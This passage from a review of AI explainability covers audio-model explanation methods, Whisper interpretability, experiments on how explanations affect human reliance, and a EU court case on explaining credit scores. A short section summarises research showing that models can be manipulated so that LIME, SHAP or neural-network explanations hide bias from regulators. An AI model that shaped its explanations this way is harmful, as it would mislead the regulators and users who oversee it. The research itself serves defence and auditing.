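Parekh and colleagues also asked 15 people how well their explanations of a New York street-noise classifier matched the named sound. Listeners preferred the team's explanations to those of SLIME, an earlier adaptation of LIME, for music, dogs and alarms, but preferred SLIME's for machinery. These ratings measure plausibility, and the team evaluated faithfulness separately.

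### Keeping a part and removing it

Researchers commonly use two scores to measure whether the part of a sound that an explanation retains matters to the classifier. Let f_c(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the clip x, let ĉ be the class it chooses, and let x_int be the retained part. Fidelity-to-input measures how often the retained part alone leads to the same answer across N clips:

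FID-I = (1/N) × sum over n of [argmax_c f_c(x_n) = argmax_c f_c(x_n,int)]

The bracket is 1 if the two classes agree and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score measures how much probability the chosen class loses when the retained part is missing:

FA = f_ĉ(x) − f_ĉ(x − x_int)

If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a full clip and 0.3 without the part the explanation retains, the faithfulness score is 0.6. The two scores can disagree for good reasons. If a dog barks twice and the explanation retains one bark, that bark alone may be enough for the answer "dog", but removing it may change the probability little because the other bark remains.

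On ESC-50, removing the patterns that Parekh and colleagues' system selected lowered the probability by a median of 0.113 at the loosest selection threshold and 0.002 at the strictest. Removing randomly chosen patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. The selected patterns therefore affect the classifier's output, but only very slightly at the strictest threshold.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained explanations to do well in both respects. Their method, L-MAC, uses a network that reads the classifier's activations and outputs a mask M, which retains some cells of the spectrogram X and hides the rest. Training minimises

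λ_in × loss(M × X) − λ_out × loss((1 − M) × X) + λ_s × (size of M)

where the loss is high if the classifier no longer gives its original answer. The first term rewards a mask that retains enough for the answer, the second one that leaves little evidence behind, and the third a small one. For ESC-50 clips with added white noise, the results were

| What the explanation retains | Average share of the spectrogram | Fidelity-to-input | Faithfulness score |
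|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 18% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| L-MAC | 6% | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Everything | 100% | 1 | 0.34 |

The last row is a baseline for the others. Removing the 6% that L-MAC selected hurt the classifier almost as much as removing the entire sound. Someone installing an alarm detector could play the selected part and hear whether it contains the alarm or, say, the hum of one particular microphone.

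But L-MAC has an advantage in this comparison because its training optimises nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. Its mask could also create evidence, since the network that produces it has access to the classifier's activations and could draw a shape that the classifier recognises. A test by Paissan and colleagues partly answers this worry. They removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest and retrained a classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell faster than after random removal, so L-MAC's cells contained information about the sound that a new classifier could not easily replace.

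They also repeated Adebayo and colleagues' test, which randomises the network's weights. L-MAC's masks changed, but Grad-CAM's maps barely did, although Grad-CAM had passed this test on photographs. A method that passes on images should therefore still be tested on sound. L-MAC's pass is weaker evidence, because a network trained to read one set of activations will probably produce different output when those activations become random.

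Fifteen listeners rated explanations of mixed recordings on a scale of 0 to 100. The basic version of L-MAC averaged 64.0, and a version with extra training to stay closer to the original recording averaged 67.2. But on a larger set of mixtures, the extra training made explanations somewhat less faithful as measured by fidelity-to-input, which fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

### Designs meant to be readable

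Fewer researchers have tried to make audio models interpretable by design. In SincNet, a network that takes raw sound, each filter in the first layer passes one band of frequencies. Training sets only the band's lower and upper limits, so an engineer can see which frequencies enter the network. The later layers are as opaque as those in an ordinary network. APNet is a prototype model, like the bird classifiers, but it uses a measure of distance suited to audio. Here too, a user may not be able to hear why the model scores two sounds as similar.

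Della Libera and colleagues used a focal modulation network (FocalNet), originally an image classifier. For each position i in its input, the network first summarises the surroundings at several scales, from nearby cells to the whole spectrogram, and then multiplies the summary by a transformed version of what is at that position:

y_i = q(x_i) × m(i, X)

The summary m(i, X), called the modulator, is a list of numbers. Its overall size at each position in the last such layer forms a map, and the explanation keeps the 10% of the spectrogram where the map is highest. The network isn't trained to make this map account for its answer. The map comes from the network's own computation, but the network processes the result further, so calling the method "interpretable by design" is generous.

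Researchers compared FocalNet with a vision transformer of similar size. They also compared each network's own map with the output of PIQ, a post hoc method from 2023. PIQ trains a second network to describe the classifier's activations with a limited set of codes, 1,024 in this experiment, before it draws a mask. The limit is meant to make the second network discard information that the classifier's decision does not depend on.

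| Classifier and explanation | Accuracy | Fidelity-to-input | Clips with the same answer, of 400 | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalNet, own map | 0.774 | 0.305 | 122 | 0.0111 |
| FocalNet, PIQ | 0.774 | 0.278 | 111 | 0.0111 |
| Vision transformer, own map | 0.736 | 0.225 | 90 | 0.0109 |
| Vision transformer, PIQ | 0.736 | 0.110 | 44 | 0.0121 |

Della Libera and colleagues conclude that FocalNet is more interpretable than the transformer. Its retained part does lead to the same answer as the whole clip more often, for 122 clips against 90. But a user who heard only the explanation would usually hear something that the network classifies differently from the whole clip, as happened for the other 278 clips. The lead over PIQ on the same network is 11 clips, which chance could explain. All the results come from one of the dataset's five folds, so they don't show how much the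 ranking would vary with different training and test clips.

The faithfulness scores are even less informative. Removing the supposedly most important tenth of the sound lowered the probability by about one percentage point for every method, and FocalNet's advantage over the transformer's own map is 0.02 points. Della Libera and colleagues also report that the faithfulness score was lowest when the explanation retained nearly everything. One would expect it to be highest then, because removing the explanation leaves the classifier with almost no sound. The score may therefore depend heavily on how the classifier responds to blanked spectrograms. Before relying on such maps, a buyer could ask for both scores on recordings from the intended site, along with the scores for random and completely blank masks.

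### Testing a map one frequency band at a time

Attribution methods often produce different explanations of the same sound, and engineers who monitor machines had no objective way to choose between them. Buck and colleagues therefore compared four common methods on a detector of abnormal machine sounds, testing whether the frequencies marked as important in each method's relevance map really affect the detector. They removed one frequency band at a time, measured how much the detector's output changed, and calculated the correlation between these changes and each band's average relevance in the map.

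Suppose a detector uses four bands and two methods produce these maps:

| Band | Change when removed | Relevance in map A | Relevance in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Highest | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.93 for map A and −0.62 for map B. The detector mostly responds to the lowest band, though an engineer who expects a worn bearing to squeal might find map B convincing.

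A factory could run this test on its own detector without access to the weights, as long as the mapping method does not need them either. However, the test averages over time, so it does not penalize a map that marks the right band at the wrong moment. If a fault appears in two bands and either is enough to trigger an alarm, removing one at a time changes the detector's output little, and a map that correctly marks both will score badly. The test would also favor occlusion maps, which are made by much the same kind of removal.

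### Which words and which tone

People who use a voice assistant think in words, not frequencies. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, silence one spoken word at a time and calculate

relevance of a word = probability of the class for the whole recording − probability with the word silenced

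A model had to identify the action, the object and the location in the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", and it got all three right.

| Class | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase (action) | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Heat (object) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Bedroom (location) | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Pastor and colleagues call the explanation plausible and say that one can trust the model for this prediction. The largest number in each row falls on a sensible word. But "the" matters slightly more than "turn" for the action, and silencing "heat" cuts the probability of "bedroom" by almost a third. Sudden silence mid-sentence may affect the model's output whichever word it replaces, or the model may have learned to associate "heat" with the bedroom. Replacing "heat" with "lights" in a new recording would help to decide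 between these possibilities.

The method is more useful across a whole dataset, where it showed, for example, that the model wrongly associated the word "pause" with the action "decrease". Pastor and colleagues also changed how the recordings sounded without changing the words. On average, adding white noise lowered the probability of the chosen action by 0.59, adding echo lowered it by 0.27, and changing the pitch lowered it by no more than 0.04. Noise is therefore a much greater risk for this model than an unusually high or low voice. A maker of voice assistants can run the same tests on any model that outputs probabilities.

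### Inside a speech recogniser

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, has an encoder that turns sound into activations and a decoder that writes the text. Engineers often assume that the encoder deals only with sound and that expectations about language come from the decoder. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Transcription*, using 700 artificial recordings of sentences with an unlikely word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". In 153 of them, Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one.

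The team then disrupted the model's components one at a time by mixing in the activations each produces for white noise. Disrupting the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, so the encoder contributes to the bias towards likely words. This figure probably overstates how well the team located the bias, because it seems to count a sentence as restored if any of many attempts succeeded. The recordings are also a useful test for anyone who transcribes medical or legal speech, where the unlikely word may be the important one. Running the test doesn't require access to the model's activations.

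Whisper also sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times. For 102 recordings that tended to cause this, Glazer and colleagues replaced activations in the decoder with those from normal recordings. Intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, which draw on the encoder's output, suppressed 78% of the repetitions. An engineer with access to the weights could monitor this head. Before altering it, they would have to check that the change leaves ordinary transcripts intact.

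*AudioSAE* trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of Whisper and on HuBERT, a model that learns from speech by predicting hidden segments. It found features for laughter, whispering and the beginning and end of speech. According to the paper's summary, more than half of the features remain consistent when training starts from different random numbers. For HuBERT this is true of the late layers. In the last layer, 3,164 of 6,144 features had a match, but in the first only 419 did. Almost none of HuBERT's features corresponded to Whisper's, so an inspector would have to label each model's features separately.

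To make the letter "A" unrecognisable, the team had to delete 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, whereas researchers have erased some concepts from language models by removing only tens. The features could be used to identify the speech sound at a given moment with about 90% accuracy, but a result counted as correct if any of the roughly 50 features active at a time had the right label.

### Text for recordings without speech

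One troubling fault of Whisper is that it writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tests two versions of the model on 26,963 clips of traffic, background noise and other sounds. Whisper's built-in filter, which is supposed to suppress output for such clips, failed on 72.6% of them with the small version and 86.9% with the large one.

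A simple classifier could partly predict these failures from the encoder's activations. For the large version, its AUC (0.5 is guessing) averaged 0.77 across layers, or 0.80 when it used sparse autoencoder features. After the team adjusted the 10 to 25 features most closely connected with the failures, the failure rate fell to 14.1% for the small version and 27.3% for the large one.

The fix made speech recognition moderately less accurate in English, where the large version's word error rate on clear speech rose from 2.1% to 3.7%. An earlier method that retrained a few attention heads produced fewer failures and errors in English. In Chinese, the large version's character error rate rose from 9.3% to 59.9% on one test set, probably because the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Aparin and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss of accuracy as small. Because the loss varies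 by language, a company that adopts such a fix has to test it in every language its customers speak.

The strength of the adjustment also matters. In AudioSAE's experiments, a moderate adjustment reduced false detections of speech from 37% to 11% and raised word errors only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength almost eliminated false detections but raised word errors to 98.4%. Both studies relied on Whisper's own estimate of whether someone was speaking, and Aparin and colleagues also used its confidence in the text. Neither study had people read the transcripts to calculate the false-detection rates, so these rates measure Whisper's estimates more directly than the invented text.

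### What a model represents but does not use

Glazer and colleagues found that a linear probe on Whisper's decoder could perfectly distinguish speech from other sounds at many layers, even though they had chosen non-speech sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. Whisper therefore represented the distinction but still produced text when there was no speech. However, the probe read the activations after Whisper had finished writing, so the distinction may have become clear too late to prevent this. The probe could still be used to flag transcripts for human review.

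Evidence that models ignore prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech, is weaker. A probe on Whisper's encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy. Qwen2-Audio, which combines this encoder with a language model, answered correctly 87.8% of the time when asked for the speaker's gender. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the model encodes more information than its answers reflect. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled recordings, while the model was only given a question. Gender is also not prosody, although pitch is a cue to both. Pastor and colleagues found that pitch had a tiny effect, but they studied a different model and used spoken commands, where ignoring pitch is correct.

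*AR&D* gives some evidence that Qwen2-Audio can use tone of voice. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. To find recordings that represent each feature, it scores each clip by multiplying the feature's average activation by the share of the clip in which the feature is active. A feature that reaches 8 in one of ten moments and is otherwise inactive averages 0.8 and scores 0.08. One that stays at 1 for eight of the ten also averages 0.8 but scores 0.64. The score therefore favours clips in which the feature lasts. Other models then caption the selected clips and summarise the captions into a name for the feature.

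Experts gave 50 of these names an average rating of 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names given to ordinary neurons. They heard only the most representative clips, so the ratings don't show what else activates a feature. In a stronger test, the researchers adjusted features for happiness, and the model's answer changed from "neutral" to "happy" for 75% of recordings. Adjusting features for anger changed "happy" to "angry" for 47%. Information about emotion can therefore influence the answer, but the test doesn't show how much it does in normal use. A call centre could use the same method to check if features for a caller's gender affect the model's judgement of whether the caller is angry.

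### When sound and text disagree

Chen and colleagues traced where audio-language models combine a recording with the text of a question. They replaced the recording with silence, then restored the original activations at the text positions, one layer at a time. In the DeSTA models, the probability of the right answer recovered gradually and levelled off after about layer 15. In the Qwen models, it stayed near zero until the last third of the network, then rose sharply. In Voxtral, it recovered early.

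Restoring only the last position before the answer had the largest effect in every model. This is inevitable in the final layers, because the model calculates its answer from that position, so the informative result is how early the recovery begins. The researchers also saw smaller effects at the words that name the possible answers. They suggest monitoring these positions for signs that a model is guessing from the text, but did not test such a monitor.

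*Who Wins the Conflict?* tested Qwen2-Audio and another model, Ultravox, on recordings paired with contradictory text, such as "closed stations" in one and "open stations" in the other. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and about half the time when the recording came last. Ultravox favoured the text in either order.

The team then identified the components that mattered most for processing the text and switched them off. Ultravox then followed the recording in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the type of contradiction, up from 18 to 37%. The information from the recording was therefore still available. The team concludes that the text components actively suppress it, but the result would probably be similar if the text and the recording simply competed and one of them had been removed.

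A milder intervention copied activations for the sound from late layers into earlier ones, which raised the average share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%. The paper treats 50% as balanced, a sensible reference for an experiment but not the right goal for every product. For example, a service that checks transcripts against recordings should nearly always follow the recording. Its operator can measure this without access to the model's activations by submitting deliberately wrong transcripts, placed both before and after the recording.

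## What explanations do to people's trust

The listeners' ratings of audio explanations measured how plausible the explanations seemed, not whether they help people decide when to believe the model. Studies that tested this second question on people have mostly used text, tables and images, and their results are mixed at best.

### Stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers use "trust" for at least three outcomes. Stated trust is what people report, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do with the model's answer, such as adopting it or moving their own estimate towards it. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

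Stated trust is the easiest to measure. In their healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 papers that measured trust and only two that measured reliance. They define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence.

Reliance is also a limited measure, because more reliance is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. People relied on the model more when the explanation gave a range of values, but not significantly more when it gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case.

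Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and makes the final decision, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (80 cases) | 68 | 74 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the model | 76 | 88 |
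| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, she accepts six more right answers and six more wrong ones. She relies on the answers more, and would probably report more trust, but she makes no more correct decisions than before. She has also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. She used to accept 85% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and now she accepts 92.5% and 70%.

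Explanations can raise a person's accuracy just by making her agree with the model more often. Suppose a model is right 95 times in 100, and explanations make a user more likely to follow both its right and wrong answers. Her score could rise from about 84 to 89 out of 100 without her getting any better at spotting errors, and she would have scored 95 by always following the model.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice

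In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations in earlier research had brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, but the model was still more accurate on its own. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with a model's help 74.6%, and the model alone 87.0%.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the admission test for American law schools. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME or an expert had chosen. For the law school questions,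 it was an expert's short argument for the model's answer.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was better than the model alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights for the model's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the invented example.

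Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's errors there obvious and may have learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried explanations that argued for both possible answers when the model's confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the model less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who doubts the model's answer still has to find the right one. People nevertheless liked the expert-made version. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

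### A formula that everyone could read

LIME's highlights may be unfaithful to the model, so a model that is interpretable by design might give better results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula that added up an amount for each feature. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

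In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who had the eight-feature version as a black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely. (The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.)

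The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing it should have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole.

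Two later experiments suggest why. When people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, the disadvantage of the visible formula disappeared. It also essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had overloaded people, who then failed to notice that the apartment was unusual.

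The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a doctor with a familiar scoring rule might do better. Still, the result weakens one argument for readable models. Rudin recommends them partly because people can check them, but people don't necessarily check a model when they can. The readable formula did help the researchers. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see how much the formula would add for each one, and they say a black box would have been harder to analyse in this way.

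### Rating job applicants

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured stated trust and reliance in the same people. They showed 218 participants the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, along with a software rating of each applicant, and asked them to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. The software's rating was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

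Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualities, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating. The charts for the inaccurate ratings were wrong too. In one, English skills lowered the rating of an applicant who spoke English fluently. Participants could have found the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV, and Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to help them notice such errors.

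People's own ratings differed from the software's by an average of 14.7 points when the software was accurate and 26.9 points when it was not. But people with charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people without them, while the charts made no significant difference to how closely people followed the accurate ones. The charts raised people's reported understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale and left stated trust almost unchanged, so neither measure alone would have shown that the charts kept people closer to inaccurate ratings.

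The effect on reliance was small, and the team found it in an exploratory analysis after their prediction had failed. The "accurate" ratings also depend on the judgement of six graduate students. The finding is credible because it agrees with the earlier results on beer reviews and law school questions.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely on a model more, even when it was wrong. One likely reason is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that supports this, in which people dealt best with a model's errors under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

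Studies of stated trust are hard to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote text to accompany visual explanations, and people who read it reported more understanding and more trust. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the rise in trust (0.239 of a total effect of 0.255). But both measures were self-reported, and Hunsicker's participants also felt that they understood more while they followed bad ratings more closely.

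### Pooling the studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this "moderate" in the abstract, but on the scale they use later in the paper, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak. The two measures share about 4% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Results varied widely between studies. Most studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation is mainly evidence about the trust people report.

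*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies that measured the share of correct decisions instead. The effects below are differences between group averages, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores.

| People with AI advice and explanations, compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| People with no support | 0.52 |
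| People with AI advice but no explanations | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 |

Only the 0.09 effect isolates what explanations add, because the 0.52 effect also includes the benefit of the advice itself. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 amounts to less than one extra correct decision in 100. Weaker studies reported larger gains, and when Haag left out those at high risk of bias, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag compared three kinds of explanation (attributions, examples and counterfactuals) and found no significant difference between them.

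Even the small gain may not reflect better judgement, since people score higher simply by agreeing more often with an accurate model. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Interventions such as explanations improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In these experiments, people had to notice a wrong answer. It may be harder to notice that a model gets right answers from a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. (Adebayo had also led the randomisation tests of attribution maps.)

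The team trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time. They then compared explanations of such a network with explanations of a normal one, using images *without* the cue. Someone who doesn't know about a cue may well be looking at such images, and the explanations won't alert her to it if they are alike for both networks.

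None of the methods tested could reliably detect an unknown cue. Some attribution maps also highlighted a cue that the network did not rely on.

In a second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw attribution maps, concept activation scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect a shortcut. In the informed group, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut relied on a visible cue. Concept scores also require users to choose which concept to test, so users must already suspect a particular shortcut.

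However, attribution maps revealed the source tag in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who inspects 20 maps at random has a 99% chance of seeing a cue that common, but only an 18% chance if the cue is in one picture in 100. They must still recognise it as a fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. But it proposes a way to score explanation methods, and a method could score well even if people don't notice what it reveals.

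### Explanations built to mislead

A developer can also design a model so that its explanations hide a fault. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that these two methods can miss bias in a classifier that treats the altered inputs they generate differently from real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a similar danger for neural networks, in which further training can drastically change the explanations while barely affecting accuracy. In its example, a lazy developer finds a bias in an income-prediction model and hides it from regulators instead of removing it. The paper claims that regulators could not detect the bias without the original model or the training data. This seems too strong if they can run the model, since they could compare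 its predictions for people who differ only in, say, sex. But a regulator who looked only at the explanation would be deceived. Her trust would also be unwarranted, because the explanation would look just as unbiased if the bias were worse.

### How few papers test explanations on people

MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in a news release that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. The original paper, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as 128. Both counts round to 0.7%, but the way the researchers arrived at this figure makes it much too low.

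A search of the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" found 253 papers, and only those were read. In 128 of them, the explanations had been tested on people. In 109 they had not, and the other 16 papers were off topic. The 128 leave out any paper that describes its experiment in other words. The search terms did not include "user study", for example. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper mentions "user studies" but none of the required phrases, so this search would have missed an experiment with 1,626 participants.

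Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, the true share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users. That figure is probably more accurate for such conferences, and it still supports their complaint. The quality of the tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many evaluations did little more than ask participants whether they found the method explainable.

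### Whom explanations helped

Explanations were most useful to people who could check them against something else. Adebayo's informed participants knew which cue to look for. The readers of book reviews could apparently see for themselves when the model was wrong. DeGrave's team could check its attribution maps by altering the X-rays. A readable formula clearly helped people predict what the model would do, which matters to anyone who applies a decision rule without a computer.

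There is much less evidence about experts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with knowledge of the subject or of AI. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that the effect of different explanations varied with users' expertise, but it measured only stated trust. Expertise may not stop people from accepting wrong advice when the explanation is fluent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed written reasons from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong.

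## How opacity limits oversight of deployed models

The people in those experiments saw an answer and decided whether to accept it. Overseeing a model in use also means deciding whether to release it, contesting its decisions, and stopping it when it begins to fail. Different people do these jobs, and their access to the model differs. A customer whom a bank turns down usually has none, the employee who works with the model sees its outputs, and the company that trained it has every parameter. Opacity hampers all of them, but each lacks something different.

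### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a decision with serious effects on them solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court had held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already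 had.

A phone operator turned CK down after profiling treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The company that produced her credit score told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" in it. In 2019, an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the company added nothing and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged the city, a Viennese court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, indicated very good credit, which contradicted the profiling behind the refusal. The explanation was apparently unfaithful, but she could not have learned this from the explanation itself and had reason to doubt it only because the operator had turned her down.

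An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The company therefore has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the calculation. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data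 would have changed the result, but left that for the Viennese court to decide. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, she must be able to understand both which data the company used and how it used them.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, and "concise" requires it to be brief. In Søgaard's formula for summaries, these aims compete, because a shorter summary usually departs further from the model. The judgment does not specify how far an explanation may depart from the calculation before it stops describing what the company did.

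The Court ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret is incompatible with the GDPR.

Disclosing the model to a judge or an expert addresses secrecy but does much less about scale. They would learn little about CK from a file of parameters, and would learn more by running the model on her data and on altered copies of that data. This test would require the company to keep the exact version of the model that produced her score, since an updated version might produce a different score.

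### What a deep network's deployer could tell her

The Court's suggestion about changes in the data is the easiest part for the user of a deep network to carry out, because it only requires running the model. It can work even where attribution fails. In the switch network with both switches on, for example, it would reveal the effect of each switch, which integrated gradients misses.

Changing one item of data at a time can miss the reasons for a decision when either of two reasons would be enough. Suppose a credit network refuses everyone who lives in a certain district and everyone who has moved house in the past year. An applicant who fits both descriptions would still be refused if only her address or only her date of moving were different, so changing either one alone would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Changing items in pairs would reveal the rule. With 20 items there are 190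 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which a computer can try quickly. With 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and many of the altered applicants would be unlike any real person.

A company can also choose which alternatives to mention. It might truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have got her the contract and leave out that being a man would have done so too. Sex was among the data that the expert in her case listed as possible factors. Only the omitted alternative would give her strong grounds for a complaint. A list of alternatives therefore needs to be checked by someone who can run the model and choose which changes to test independently of the company.

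If a deep network takes a table of personal data, its deployer (the organisation that uses it) could probably give the kind of answer the Court suggested even if nobody understood any of the network's hidden units. That answer might not describe the "principles actually applied", because a few alternative inputs show only how the network behaves around one applicant, and it might treat the next applicant quite differently. The Court did not have to consider a model whose own makers cannot state its principles, since the expert in CK's case could ask for a mathematical formula short enough to be useful. But if complexity is no excuse, a company that cannot find a faithful short explanation may have to choose another model. It would lose little performance by switching if Rudin is right that readable models often perform about as well on such data.

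The company would find it harder to comply if it used a language model that read CK's bank statements and letters. The input would have no separate address field to change, and the model's written reasons may leave out what influenced its answer. The company would have to rewrite her documents in several ways, rerun the model on each version and report which changes affected the answer.

### An employee with a stop button

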